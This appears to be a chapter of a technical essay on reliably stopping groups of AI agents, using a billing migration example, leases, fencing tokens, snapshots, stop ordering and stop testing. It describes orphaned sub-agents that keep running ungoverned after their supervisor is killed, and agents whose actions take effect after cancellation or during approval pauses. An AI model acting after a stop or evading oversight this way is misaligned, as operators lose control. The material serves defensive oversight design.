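A harness that refuses tool calls stops only one agent. That agent may already have handed work to others, which have their own harnesses, instructions, credentials and queues. Suppose an orchestrator started the four agents in the billing migration, and the cancelling agent then handed 1,000 of its customers to a helper agent run by the old billing system's vendor. If someone kills the orchestrator's process, the other five agents keep working. They may not detect that it has stopped until they try to report their results.

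According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one risk of letting agents create other agents is that sub-agents "continue running invisibly and ungoverned" after someone terminates their supervising agent. Programmers call these sub-agents orphans. The paper attributes the problem to gaps in how companies keep track of their agents, and recommends passing any interruption of a parent agent down to its sub-agents.

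### Passing a stop down the tree

Delegated work forms a tree with the orchestrator at the top. In the simplest scheme, each harness that receives a stop passes it on to the agents below. However, the tree can grow while the stop is spreading. If an agent creates a second helper just after its harness has sent the stop to the first, the second helper never receives it.

The harness can prevent this if it stops creating helper agents before it passes the stop on. It also has to add each helper to its list before starting it. Every existing helper is then on the list, and no new one can appear. If every harness works this way, the stop reaches the whole tree. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, similarly requires that after an emergency stop, no start command takes effect on the stopped operations until someone resets the stop by hand.

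Some agent platforms already pass a stop from an agent down to its sub-agents. On Cloudflare's platform, aborting a sub-agent also aborts any sub-agents beneath it. But the aborted agent starts again the next time its parent calls it, so an orchestrator that is still running could accidentally restart it.

OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes a command that kills one or all of a session's sub-agents. But when OpenClaw's central program restarts, recently interrupted sub-agents resume automatically, even after a forced kill. This is convenient after a crash, but someone who killed the processes to stop the agents, as Summer Yue did, would want them to stay stopped. The software should check for a stored stop order before it resumes anything.

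Passing a stop down the tree also fails if a harness in the middle has crashed, because the stop can't reach anything below it. An operator who kills the orchestrator first causes the same problem for the whole tree.

### Parents that wait for their children

Structured concurrency is a programming rule under which a task cannot end until every task it started has ended. If an operator cancels the orchestrator, the program cancels each sub-agent, waits for them all to finish cleaning up, and only then reports that the orchestrator has ended. The report therefore means that every agent in the tree has ended. If one sub-agent is in a 90-second call that nobody can interrupt, the report may take 90 seconds to arrive. The delay is annoying, but an earlier report would be false because the call would still be running.

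The rule helps only if the program can tell when the work has ended. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks with small workflows that used no AI model and recorded when each action took effect. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool ran on a separate thread, a common arrangement for slow tools. Cancellation ended the wait for the tool but left the tool running. In the JavaScript framework, it happened even without a separate thread.

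Khan also found public reports of the same problem, including a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to the end after its user cancelled it. Other users described cancellations that didn't reach the deepest active agent. These reports show that the problem occurs in practice, though not how often.

Khan ran the same test on Temporal, a system that keeps long jobs going through crashes. Temporal delivers a cancellation to a running step only when the step sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working. A step with heartbeats stopped in time, while the same step without them took effect after the cancellation. Long tool calls should therefore check regularly for cancellation.

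Structured concurrency can't extend to another company's computers. The migration program can only ask the vendor's helper to stop.

### What a cancel message guarantees

Agents in different organisations can hand tasks to each other through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent that receives a cancel request will attempt to cancel the task, but "success is not guaranteed". The task may already have finished, or the agent may not support cancellation at that stage. The agent can return an error to report that the task is not cancellable. Sending the request again is safe because, under version 1.0, repeated cancellations have the same effect as one.

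A2A has no message that cancels every task. As *Airlock* notes, the operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time. The list shows at most 50 tasks per page by default, with the most recently updated first. If a new task appears while the operator is working through the second page, it goes to the top of the first page and the operator misses it. The operator should therefore block new tasks before listing the existing ones, and list them again at the end.

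The list also omits tasks that the client doesn't have permission to see. A2A lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal workings, so the billing company may not know whether the vendor's helper has passed some of its 1,000 customers to another agent.

The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, handles ordinary requests and long-running tasks differently. A server may ignore the cancellation of an ordinary request, for example if it can't stop the work. Over HTTP, the July 2026 version of the protocol requires servers to treat a dropped connection as a cancellation, so a network fault can cancel work that nobody meant to stop.

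For long-running work, a server can give the client a task number to check later. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and may end as "completed". The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation, but a harness that has to account for partial work should keep the task number and continue checking until the task reaches a final status.

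An agent can finish its work while a cancellation request is still on its way, and the protocols differ in what the sender then learns. The Agent Client Protocol gives the clearest result because the receiver must answer the original request whether or not it cancels the work.

| Cancel message | Can the work continue? | What the sender learns if the work had already finished |
|---|---|---|
| A2A task | yes | an error saying the task can't be cancelled |
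| Model Context Protocol, ordinary request | yes | often nothing, as the sender should ignore a late answer |
| Model Context Protocol, long-running task | yes | an acknowledgement, then "completed" if the sender checks |
| Agent Client Protocol request | yes | the normal answer |

A cancellation can arrive before the request it is meant to cancel. The Model Context Protocol's Ruby library sends the two over separate connections when it uses HTTP. If the cancellation arrives first, the server may ignore it because it hasn't yet received the request, and then carry out the request when it arrives. The calling program reports the request as cancelled whether or not the server carries it out.

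Work is easier to cancel while it is still in the sender's own queue. *CancelTask*, from the developer documentation of the defence technology company Anduril, describes a system that immediately cancels any task it has not yet sent out. Once a task has gone to an agent, that agent decides whether it can be cancelled. If the company sent the vendor's helper 50 customers at a time instead of all 1,000, it would keep most of the work in its own queue, where it could still cancel it.

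A cancel message is still worth sending, because it gives a cooperative agent a chance to clean up. But the company needs another way to stop agents that ignore it or never receive it.

### Permission that runs out

A lease is permission to act that expires unless someone renews it. In the billing migration, a service outside the group could give each harness a 10-second lease and renew it every three seconds. To stop the group, the operator turns off renewals. The stop then reaches even an orphan on a forgotten server, if its harness checks the lease before every tool call.

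The delay has an upper limit. Let *L* be the length of the lease, *ε* the largest clock error over that time, and *C* the length of the longest call that nobody can interrupt. In the worst case, the service renews a lease just before the operator gives the order. Measured from the order:

- the last action starts no later than *L* + *ε*
- the last action ends no later than *L* + *ε* + *C*

With a 10-second lease, 0.1 seconds of clock error and a 90-second call, the last action starts within 10.1 seconds and ends within 100.1 seconds. Four agents each taking 10 actions a second could start about 400 actions before their leases expire.

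The next table shows the effect of changing the lease, assuming that the clock error stays the same.

| Lease | Last action starts by | Last action ends by | Actions four agents could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.1 seconds | 91.1 seconds | 44 |
| 10 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 100.1 seconds | 404 |
| 60 seconds | 60.1 seconds | 150.1 seconds | 2,404 |

A shorter lease allows fewer actions after a stop, as the table shows, but it also means that a shorter loss of connection to the lease service will stop healthy agents. With a 10-second lease, a network fault of about that length halts the migration, possibly leaving hundreds of customers without a payment schedule. With a 60-second lease, the agents would keep working through most brief faults, but they could take six times as many actions after a real stop. Whichever lease it chooses, the company should treat an expired lease like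 any other stop and have a wind-down ready for it.

How quickly the agents stop also depends on who renews their leases. Suppose the service renews only the orchestrator's lease, and each agent renews the leases of the agents it started. The orchestrator could renew the cancelling agent's lease just before its own runs out, and the cancelling agent could do the same for the helper. The orchestrator would then stop within 10.1 seconds, the cancelling agent within 20.2 and the helper within 30.3. No agent's lease should expire later than its parent's, so that the whole tree stops within 10.1 seconds.

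These limits hold only if the harness sends each request immediately after checking the lease. If its computer freezes for 30 seconds between the check and the request, the request goes out long after the lease has expired. The harness can't reliably detect this, so the receiving system has to detect it.

### Refusing late requests

A fencing token is a number attached to each request that increases over time. Suppose the four billing agents are working under number 7. When the operator stops them, the lease service issues number 8 and tells both billing databases to refuse requests with a lower number. The agents can still send about 400 requests before their leases expire, but the databases will reject them, along with the request from the computer that froze.

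The service has to notify the databases of number 8 itself. Otherwise, a database would keep accepting number 7 until it received the first request carrying number 8.

The recovery program works under number 8, so it doesn't have to wait for the old leases to expire. The limit of 300 customers in the planning example was based on a full 60 seconds of repairs at 5 schedules a second. If the recovery program had to wait 10.1 seconds before starting, it could create only 249 schedules, so the limit would have to be lower.

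Each database should check the number when a change takes effect. If it checked only when the request arrived, a 90-second operation that began before the stop could still finish and change the data.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested what happens to an action that agents have already scheduled when a stop comes. The action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the work and in one that only withdrew the permission behind it. In two runs that also set up a fence at the receiving end, the fence blocked the action. The fence also worked in a run with a restart and in another where an outdated process tried to act. These were simulations without real outside services, so they test the method's logic more than its practical performance.

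Many services, such as ordinary mail providers, can't check fencing tokens. The company can instead put a gateway in front of them that holds the only credentials and checks each request. Khan's SoundGate is one such gateway, and it rejects actions from cancelled runs. It blocked late actions in all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. It works only if every action goes through it.

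### Checking that everything has stopped

The operator may also need to know when the agents have finished, for example before shutting down their servers. Asking each agent whether it is idle isn't enough, because a message that will start more work may still be on its way. The cancelling agent might send the helper a message with 50 more customers, then truthfully report that it is idle. The helper, which hasn't received the message yet, might also truthfully report that it is idle.

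In 1980, Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method for detecting when work that spreads from a single starting point has ended. Adapted to agents, the method requires each harness to count how many of its sent messages are still unacknowledged.

1. When an idle agent receives work, it becomes active and records the sender as its parent.
2. If more messages arrive while it is active, it acknowledges them immediately.
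3. It acknowledges its parent's original message only when it is idle and other agents have acknowledged everything it sent.
4. When the orchestrator is idle and has no unacknowledged messages, the whole job has ended.

In the example, the message about the 50 customers keeps the cancelling agent's count above zero. The cancelling agent therefore can't acknowledge the orchestrator's message, and the orchestrator can't declare the job finished.

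The method assumes that an idle agent becomes active only when it receives a message. An agent with a job scheduled for midnight breaks this assumption, because it can look finished until then and start work without a message. The method also assumes that no agent crashes. A crashed helper may never send its acknowledgement, leaving the orchestrator waiting forever. Waiting is safer than wrongly declaring the job finished, but someone will eventually have to investigate.

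Zhu and Wang argue that the test for a stop should be whether the permission the operator withdrew can still lead to anything new, rather than whether the agents are idle. Even when every agent is idle, a valid credential or a scheduled job can still cause an action. An agent that several teams share may also be busy with legitimate work for another team.

In this design, a central record withdraws the permission and blocks any further delegation under it. Each outside service then installs a fence, which rejects new requests made under that permission, and signs a statement of what it accepted before the fence. A separate program checks that every recorded handoff between services has reached a known final state. A shared agent can continue work for another team if that team's permission covers the work, but the agent must explicitly switch to that permission.

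The checking program reports that the old permission can no longer cause new actions, that it still can, or that the evidence is insufficient. It never treats a timeout as a successful stop. If a service offers no reliable way to check, refuse or expire old requests, the evidence about it remains insufficient. Zhu and Wang prove that the method is sound under certain assumptions. The hardest to meet is probably that there is a complete list of places where the old permission could take effect, since a company that has lost track of its sub-agents won't have one.

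### How much one button should stop

Machine-safety engineers decide in advance what each emergency stop should cover. They call this its span of control, which an ISO standard defines as the section of machinery controlled by a particular stop device. The standard also requires a design in which nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button, so the designer has to weigh them beforehand.

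The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires machines designed to work together to have stop controls that can also stop related equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous. For example, if someone stops a packing machine but the conveyor feeding it keeps running, boxes may pile up and fall on a worker.

The same rule helps decide which billing agents should stop together. If only the creating agent stops, the cancelling agent will keep removing 10 schedules a second, and after seven and a half minutes all 5,000 customers who have not yet moved will have no schedule. If only the cancelling agent stops, the creating agent can usefully continue up to customer 5,500, but after that it will give customers a second active schedule. The emailing agent would also soon announce moves that had not happened. These three agents therefore need a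 shared stop, while the copying agent could continue without doing much harm.

This is a different grouping from the delegation tree, because none of the three agents started the others. A stop that travels only from parents to children would miss the connection between them. In the system described in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), cancelling a sub-agent lets the tasks that were waiting for it go ahead, with a cancellation marker in place of its result. This is reasonable for a research job that can manage without one source, but in the billing migration it could let emails go out to customers whose new schedules the cancelled agent never created.

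Khan found a similar gap with pauses. When one branch of a workflow paused for a person's approval, an action in a parallel branch could take effect before the person decided. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with four live models, on tasks chosen to provoke it. It never happened when the actions went through SoundGate. The problem should be less common in everyday use, because the models usually took consequential actions one at a time on a customer-service benchmark.

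A span of control can also be too wide. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. Halting the whole account might stop agents that had nothing to do with the migration, including any that customers were relying on.

Some equipment has to keep running during an emergency stop. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which holds a piece of metal in place while a machine works on it. Switching it off could release the piece while the machine is still slowing down. In the billing migration, the recovery program, its logs and the service that issues fencing tokens should all stay on. But the vendor's helper belongs within the span, so the company should make sure it can block the helper's access to the old billing system before assigning the helper any customers.

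## In what order the agents should stop

Even when a stop can reach every agent, halting them all at once may be a mistake. In the billing migration, the cancelling agent is 500 customers ahead of the creating agent, and an instant halt leaves that gap in place. Stopping the cancelling agent first can let the creating agent catch up, while stopping the creating agent first can widen the gap.

### How the order changes the damage

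Both agents handle 10 customers a second, and the damage depends on how long each one keeps working after the stop order goes out.

| Cancelling agent continues for | Creating agent continues for | Customers with no schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 seconds | 500 |
| 30 seconds | 0 seconds | 800 |
| 0 seconds | 30 seconds | 200 |
| 0 seconds | 50 seconds | 0 |

If *G* is the gap when the stop order goes out, and the first agent handles *a* customers a second for another *s* seconds while the second handles *b* a second for another *t* seconds, the final gap is *G* + *as* − *bt*. This gives 500 + 10 × 30 = 800 in the second row and 500 − 10 × 50 = 0 in the last row.

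The formula holds only until the gap reaches zero, so the harness should stop the creating agent at the last customer whose old schedule is gone, regardless of how much time has passed.

Stopping all the agents at the same moment is also hard, because the stop command takes time to spread. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, no shutdown method can finish sooner than a message can cross the network. Unless someone plans the order in which the agents stop, it depends on when the command reaches each one. If the cancelling agent's harness loses its connection for 30 seconds, the company ends up with the 800 stranded customers shown in the table, even though nobody chose that outcome.

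Leases reduce the spread but don't remove it. If a service renews 10-second leases every 3 seconds, one harness may stop 7 seconds after renewals end and another after 10. That difference can change the gap by up to 30 customers in either direction.

### Stopping the agents that open obligations

An obligation is work that someone must finish before the system is safe. For example, an agent that cancels an old schedule opens an obligation to create a new one, and the agent that creates the new schedule discharges it. Agents that open obligations should stop first, and agents that discharge them should keep running until they finish.

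Creating a schedule opens a smaller obligation, which is to tell the customer. The full order for the migration is therefore:

1. The copying and cancelling agents stop at once.
2. The creating agent stops after 50 seconds, at customer 5,500.
3. The emailing agent, which starts from customer 4,800, reaches customer 5,500 after 70 seconds if it also handles 10 a second.

A 60-second deadline would leave 100 customers without an email, which is tolerable. The copying agent can stop immediately only because it has already copied the records that the creating agent needs. If it were behind, it would also have to continue up to customer 5,500.

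Each agent needs its own fencing number, so that the old billing system can reject cancellations while the new one still accepts schedules. If all four agents shared one number, raising it would cut them all off at once.

Agent frameworks don't supply the stopping order. According to *Airlock*, the narrower controls built into the frameworks it compares act on a single call, message, task, run or handoff, and none identifies the agents that used a bad output. The system in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* records which subtasks depend on which, and it rejects a plan that deletes a cancelled subtask while another still depends on it. But a record of inputs can miss obligations between agents. The cancelling agent may never send the creating agent anything, so the job's designer has to add that link by hand.

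An agent can also stop early by handing its obligation to something simpler. *Conversational Concurrency with Dataspaces and Facets* (2025) describes a stockbroker program. When it closes an order, it leaves behind a small helper that holds the result until the buyer confirms receipt, then shuts down too. If a completed purchase and a cancellation arrive together, whichever the broker processes first settles the order, so the buyer gets only one answer. In the migration, the recovery program could similarly take over the 500 customers from the creating agent.

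### When no order works

Suppose two agents keep the stock records of two warehouses. When the northern agent sends goods south, it removes them from its records, and the southern agent adds them to its own when they arrive. Shipments north work the same way. Each agent relies on the other to record the goods it sends, so whichever stops first leaves some goods in neither agent's records.

The company can solve this by setting an order for the actions instead of for the agents. Both agents first stop sending goods but continue to record arrivals. Once everything in transit has been recorded, both can stop.

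Some circular dependencies are harder to break. For example, one coding agent might work on an online shop while another works on its payment service. If each change to one program requires a matching change to the other, which may then require a further change to the first, there may be no last step to wait for before stopping the agents.

These agents need a joint holding state, in which they can all pause because none is waiting for another's work. Here it would be a pair of compatible versions of the two programs. The harness can save each pair as the agents reach it, and the live shop should run only saved pairs. When told to stop, the agents get a short time to reach the next pair. If they miss the deadline, the harness restores the last saved pair.

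Somebody also has to confirm that the whole group is holding. Zhu and Wang's design requires closing known unfinished work or moving it to another valid permission. It also requires finding any missing evidence or isolating the part it concerns. If one service stays unreachable, the confirmation may never come.

### Taking a snapshot of the whole group

Checking the agents one at a time can give inaccurate results. Suppose the cancelling agent sends the creating agent lists of 50 customers who need new schedules. If a monitoring program reads the cancelling agent just before it sends a list, and the creating agent just after the list arrives, it counts those 50 customers twice. If it reads the creating agent before the list arrives and the cancelling agent after the list has left, it misses them entirely.

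Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) solves this problem without a shared clock and without pausing the work. The method uses a marker, a special message that has no effect on the job. It assumes that messages between any two participants always arrive, and in the order in which the sender sent them. For a group of agents, the steps would be:

1. One harness records its agent's state. It then sends a marker to every agent that its own agent can message, before sending anything else.
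2. When another harness receives its first marker, it records its own agent's state and notes that nothing was in transit from the marker's sender. It then sends out markers in the same way.
3. After recording its agent's state, each harness keeps a copy of every message that arrives from another agent until a marker arrives from that agent. The copied messages are the ones in transit.
4. A harness has finished when it has a marker from every agent that can message its own. A program then collects the pieces.

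Suppose the orchestrator's harness starts the snapshot. When its marker reaches the creating agent, that agent has received 5,450 customers and created 5,000 schedules, so the harness records 450 customers still to do. A list of 50 more customers then arrives from the cancelling agent before that agent's marker does, so the harness records the list as in transit. The cancelling agent's record shows 5,500 cancellations, which matches the 5,450 customers received plus the 50 in transit. The snapshot therefore includes all 500 stranded customers, 450 on the creating agent's list and 50 in a message.

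The group may never have been in exactly this state, because the harnesses made their records at different times. But Chandy and Lamport show that the group could have reached it from the state in which the snapshot began, and could have gone on from it to the state in which the snapshot ended. An operator can therefore restore the group by reloading each agent and delivering the list of 50 again. If the agents had saved their checkpoints separately, the restored group might lose that list or repeat it.

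Snapshots are also good at detecting conditions that stay true once they become true. If agents in a joint holding state remain there until an operator releases them, a snapshot that shows the whole group holding, with no messages in transit, will still be correct when somebody reads it.

The same mechanism can carry a stop message. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* describes a version in which each process passes the message on and then sends nothing more. Stopping this way would leave the 500 customers where they are, so in the migration the stop message should go out after the ordered wind-down.

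### What the snapshot leaves out

The snapshot doesn't cover the billing systems, so it can show that the creating agent is waiting for an answer about customer 5,001, but not whether the schedule exists. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of agent checkpoints based on Chandy and Lamport's work, and explicitly places payment systems, mailboxes and remote services outside the checkpoint.

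This matters if anything has changed since the snapshot. Suppose a recovery program creates the 500 missing schedules on Friday evening, and on Monday an operator restores the agents from a snapshot taken earlier on Friday. The creating agent still has 500 customers on its list and could give each of them a second schedule, so it needs to compare its list with the billing system before it does anything.

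Agents that share a workspace can also pass information through files, and no marker travels with a file. One remedy, which Wu and colleagues' model allows, is to treat the workspace as another participant and record its state. But tools often save the workspace and the task history separately. The coding agent Cline, for example, lets a user restore the project files without restoring the task history. The history could then include a passed test for code that is no longer in the workspace.

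Each participant also has to record its state in one indivisible step. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) lists this requirement as a shortcoming of the method for the paper's purposes. A harness can meet it fairly easily between model calls, but less easily while a tool is halfway through changing files.

Even a complete and consistent record may not be worth restoring. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a record can contain a document that failed its checks or a plan based on outdated assumptions.

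### How a halted train protects the train behind

A stop can also endanger people and machines outside the group. A train that halts between stations becomes an obstacle for the next train on the line. Perez traces how British railways dealt with this, starting with the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898.

If a train stopped on the line, its rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless a signal box was nearer. The guard clipped detonators to the rail at a quarter, half and three-quarters of a mile. These were small charges that went off when a wheel passed over them. A driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

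The 1933 rule book kept the same distances, but faster trains eventually needed more stopping distance than a guard could cover on foot in time. Crews now warn the signaller by radio or telephone, or clip a wire across the two rails. The wire makes the signalling system register that stretch of track as occupied, which automatically turns the signals behind the train to danger.

When an agent halts, the agents that pass work to it should stop too, but the agents it passes work to can usually continue. If the creating agent halts, the cancelling agent has to stop, but the emailing agent can keep announcing moves that are already complete. The cancelling agent's harness should also treat silence from the creating agent as an order to stop. If the cancelling agent goes silent, the creating agent should still finish creating new schedules for customers whose old ones are gone.

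The shared count that limits the gap to 300 customers can serve the same purpose as the wire. Once the creating agent stops, the count soon reaches its limit and the cancelling agent has to stop too, even if it receives no message.

The passenger alarm on current trains applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver. Agents could have a similar alarm in addition to the emergency stop. An employee who notices a problem in one part of the migration could use it to alert a program that can stop the agents in the safe order, instead of halting that part alone.

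But the alarm has to produce a visible response. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. Nothing seemed to happen and the doors stayed shut, so about 13 people climbed out onto the track. In a similar incident at Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves off the train.

An operator who orders a stop and sees the creating agent still working might reasonably conclude that the stop has failed, and so shut down the server. A message such as "stopping, 310 customers left, 31 seconds" would make that less likely.

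### Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Fortune (2025), some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo operated hundreds of cars in the city, but it was unclear how many were on the road at the time.

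According to Waymo's explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests came in faster than the company could answer them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile phone networks failed too.

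Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, but if 200 cars request confirmation within the same minute and staff can answer 50 a minute, the last car waits four minutes, probably with a line of traffic behind it. Each stopped car may have reached its minimal risk condition while the fleet is blocking traffic across the city.

Waymo paused its service in the area and had the cars pull over and park so it could return them to depots in waves. Afterwards, it began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and update its training for police and firefighters.

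A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent. So a fleet can need an order for restarting as well as for stopping.

Over 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped at about the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Traffic police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unclear nine days later.

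On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars near San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, also reports that the cars blocked traffic. Nobody ordered this halt, but it shows how waiting can use up the power a car needs to move out of the way.

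Waymo had more warning before a storm on 18 November 2026. It tracked the weather, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the remaining service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* identifies one car that blocked a flooded intersection and one that was disabled on another street. A flood and a power cut are too different for comparing them to prove that the early reduction helped, but with fewer cars on the road, fewer could get stuck.

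### Stopping in stages or in one place

During a power cut, a fleet operator could let cars outside the affected area continue and send the others to parking places a few at a time. It could also require a car to find a place out of traffic before it waits for an answer. These measures wouldn't have helped much in Wuhan if the fault left the cars unable to drive. In that case, each car would have needed a separate fallback system that could still move it to the kerb. If the fault came from a software update, releasing the update to a few cars at a time would have limited the number that stopped.

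An expired shared credential or a model provider's outage, for example, can stop a group of agents at once. Suppose 200 agents halt together, each leaving work that takes a person 10 minutes to check. Five people would need 400 minutes to check it all, and the average job would wait more than three hours to be checked. If the company instead stops five agents every 10 minutes, the checks still take 400 minutes, but no job has to wait.

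The disadvantage is that the last five agents keep working for six and a half hours after the decision to stop. That delay is acceptable for a budget cut or planned maintenance, but if the agents are leaking customer data, the company should halt all 200 immediately and check the most urgent jobs first.

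## Testing a stop before it is needed

A careful stopping order is little use if a stop message gets lost or the recovery program's password has expired. Faults like these stay hidden until somebody tries to stop the agents, so it is better to test a stop beforehand, using made-up customers on a copy of the billing systems.

### Interrupting the job at every point

In the simplest test, the tester runs the migration on a copy, stops it after the first step and checks the result. The tester then resets the copy, runs the migration again and stops it after the second step, and so on to the end of the job.

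Stopping only between steps misses the calls in progress. Sah and colleagues list five points at which a fault can interrupt an action. For customer 5,001's new schedule, these would be:

1. before the billing system starts on the request
2. while it is making the change
3. after the change, but before the reply arrives
4. after the reply arrives, but before the harness saves it
5. while the recovery program is undoing the change

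A stop that works at one point may fail at the next. Sah and colleagues ran tests at the first three points and got very different results. Before the change, a plain retry did about as well as the more careful methods, but during a change with several parts, the retry, the idempotency keys and a local log all failed badly.

Joshi adds stop tests at moments inside the harness, such as when a reply is arriving, a person is deciding on an approval, or the harness is waiting to retry. Joshi recommends repeating some of these tests thirty times because the result can depend on small differences in timing. A fault that appears in one run in ten has only about a 4 per cent chance of not appearing in thirty runs. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten runs, and Joshi never found the cause.

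Such a failure is hard to investigate with a live model, which may act differently on the next run. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that records a run and later supplies the recorded replies while new code runs at chosen points. The tool reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times without calling a model. Recorded replies are good for testing the harness, but testers still need some live runs to see how the model responds.

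With several agents, the tester should also interfere with the stop itself. This table assumes the 10-second leases from earlier.

| Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The stop message never reaches the cancelling agent | its last cancellation starts within 10.1 seconds |
| Someone kills the orchestrator first | the other agents still stop within 10.1 seconds |
| The stop message arrives twice | the second copy changes nothing |
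| A harness freezes, then wakes after 30 seconds | the billing system refuses its late request |
| The recovery program crashes halfway | a new copy finishes the work without duplicates |

### Deciding what counts as a pass

Before the first run, the tester writes down the conditions that must hold afterwards. For the billing migration, the list might be:

- Every customer has exactly one active payment schedule.
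- No agent acts after its deadline.
- Every process that the agents started has ended.
- No customer has an email about a move that didn't happen.
- The handover record includes every call whose outcome is unknown.

The tester should check the schedules in the billing systems, because the harness's log may be wrong. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) recorded what happened in a separate database and compared that record with the agent system's log. The comparison can reveal a lost effect, where the log lists a schedule that doesn't exist, or an orphaned effect, where the schedule exists but the log never recorded the outcome.

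Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, with faults that included crashes, pauses and hard stops. In one version of the system, Xu turned off the step that checks the outside service after a crash to find out what happened. That version produced no duplicates, so a tester who counted only duplicates would have passed it. But in all 100 known cases where the crash came just after an action took effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened.

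The right final state isn't always enough either. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents tasks in GitLab, a system for managing software projects, and injected faults into their tools. In 318 of 1,879 runs, the agent left the correct files and issues but failed the full requirements, usually because it had skipped required checks. All 318 runs also lacked a valid final report. After a stop, the report could mislead someone relying on it even if the data was correct.

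A test can pass because of a protection other than the one being tested. At Lac-Mégantic, the hand brakes seemed to hold the train because the air brakes were still on. *Safe by Accident* (2026) looks for this problem in programs written by language models. It crashes each program, runs it again and judges what remains, both with and without a software library's guarantee. Similarly, fencing tokens could hide a broken harness by blocking its late requests, so a test of the harness should let the copy of the old billing system accept them.

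### Choosing among billions of orders

Several agents can take their steps in a huge number of orders. If agents take *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ steps, the number of orders is (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)! ÷ (*n*₁! × *n*₂! × … × *n*ₖ!). The table shows this number for agents that take only five steps each.

| Agents | Possible orders | Combinations of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 252 | 36 |
| 3 | 756,756 | 216 |
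| 4 | about 11.7 billion | 1,296 |

At 10 seconds a test, trying every order in which four agents could carry out five steps each would take about 3,700 years. But many orders lead to the same result. If only each agent's progress matters, each has six possible positions, from zero to five steps done, and four agents have 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, which take under four hours to test.

Calls in progress add more positions, because a request may not have taken effect yet or may have taken effect without a reply. Each agent then has 16 positions, which makes 65,536 combinations. Testing them all takes about seven and a half days, or less if several copies run at once. The shortcut also fails when order matters, such as when two agents write to the same record and the later change replaces the earlier one.

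Programmers have the same difficulty with software that does several things at once. *CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark for such programs, limits how deep its search goes. According to *REINS* (2026), testers mainly either work through the possible orders of events systematically or sample them at random with a known chance of finding a fault.

Probabilistic concurrency testing is a random method from 2010. With *n* participants and *k* steps in total, each run has a chance of at least 1 ÷ (*n* × *k*ᵈ⁻¹) of finding a fault that needs *d* particular ordering conditions. For example, a cancellation request sent just after the harness has checked for a stop is a fault with two conditions, because the check must come before the stop and the stop must come before the request.

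If four agents make five calls each, and each call has a check and a request, there are 40 steps. The stop adds a 41st step and a fifth participant. Each run then has at least a 1 in 205 chance of finding the fault, so about 613 runs give a 95 per cent chance. That number is manageable, but the tester has to control the order in which the harnesses act.

Random tests can also show where a fault lies. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, an agent framework, each with one action waiting for a person's approval. Other actions scheduled for the same step took effect during the pause in all 577 cases. Actions that came later or depended on the approval did not take effect in any of 694 cases. A designer could therefore keep consequential actions out of any step that contains an approval.

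### Measuring the stop

Five measurements cover most of what an operator needs to know:

- the time from the stop order to the last action
- the number of actions after the order
- the number of agents still running at the deadline
- the number of obligations left open
- the share of test runs that end in a safe state

The next table applies them to three imagined runs of the original billing migration, with a 60-second deadline for the planned wind-down. In the third run, the cancelling agent never receives the stop message and continues until its lease expires. The old billing system doesn't check fencing tokens.

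| Run | Last action | Actions after the order | Agents running at the deadline | Customers with no schedule | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant halt | 0 seconds | 0 | 0 | 500 | no |
| Planned wind-down | 60 seconds | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Wind-down with a lost message | 60 seconds | 1,301 | 0 | 1 | no |

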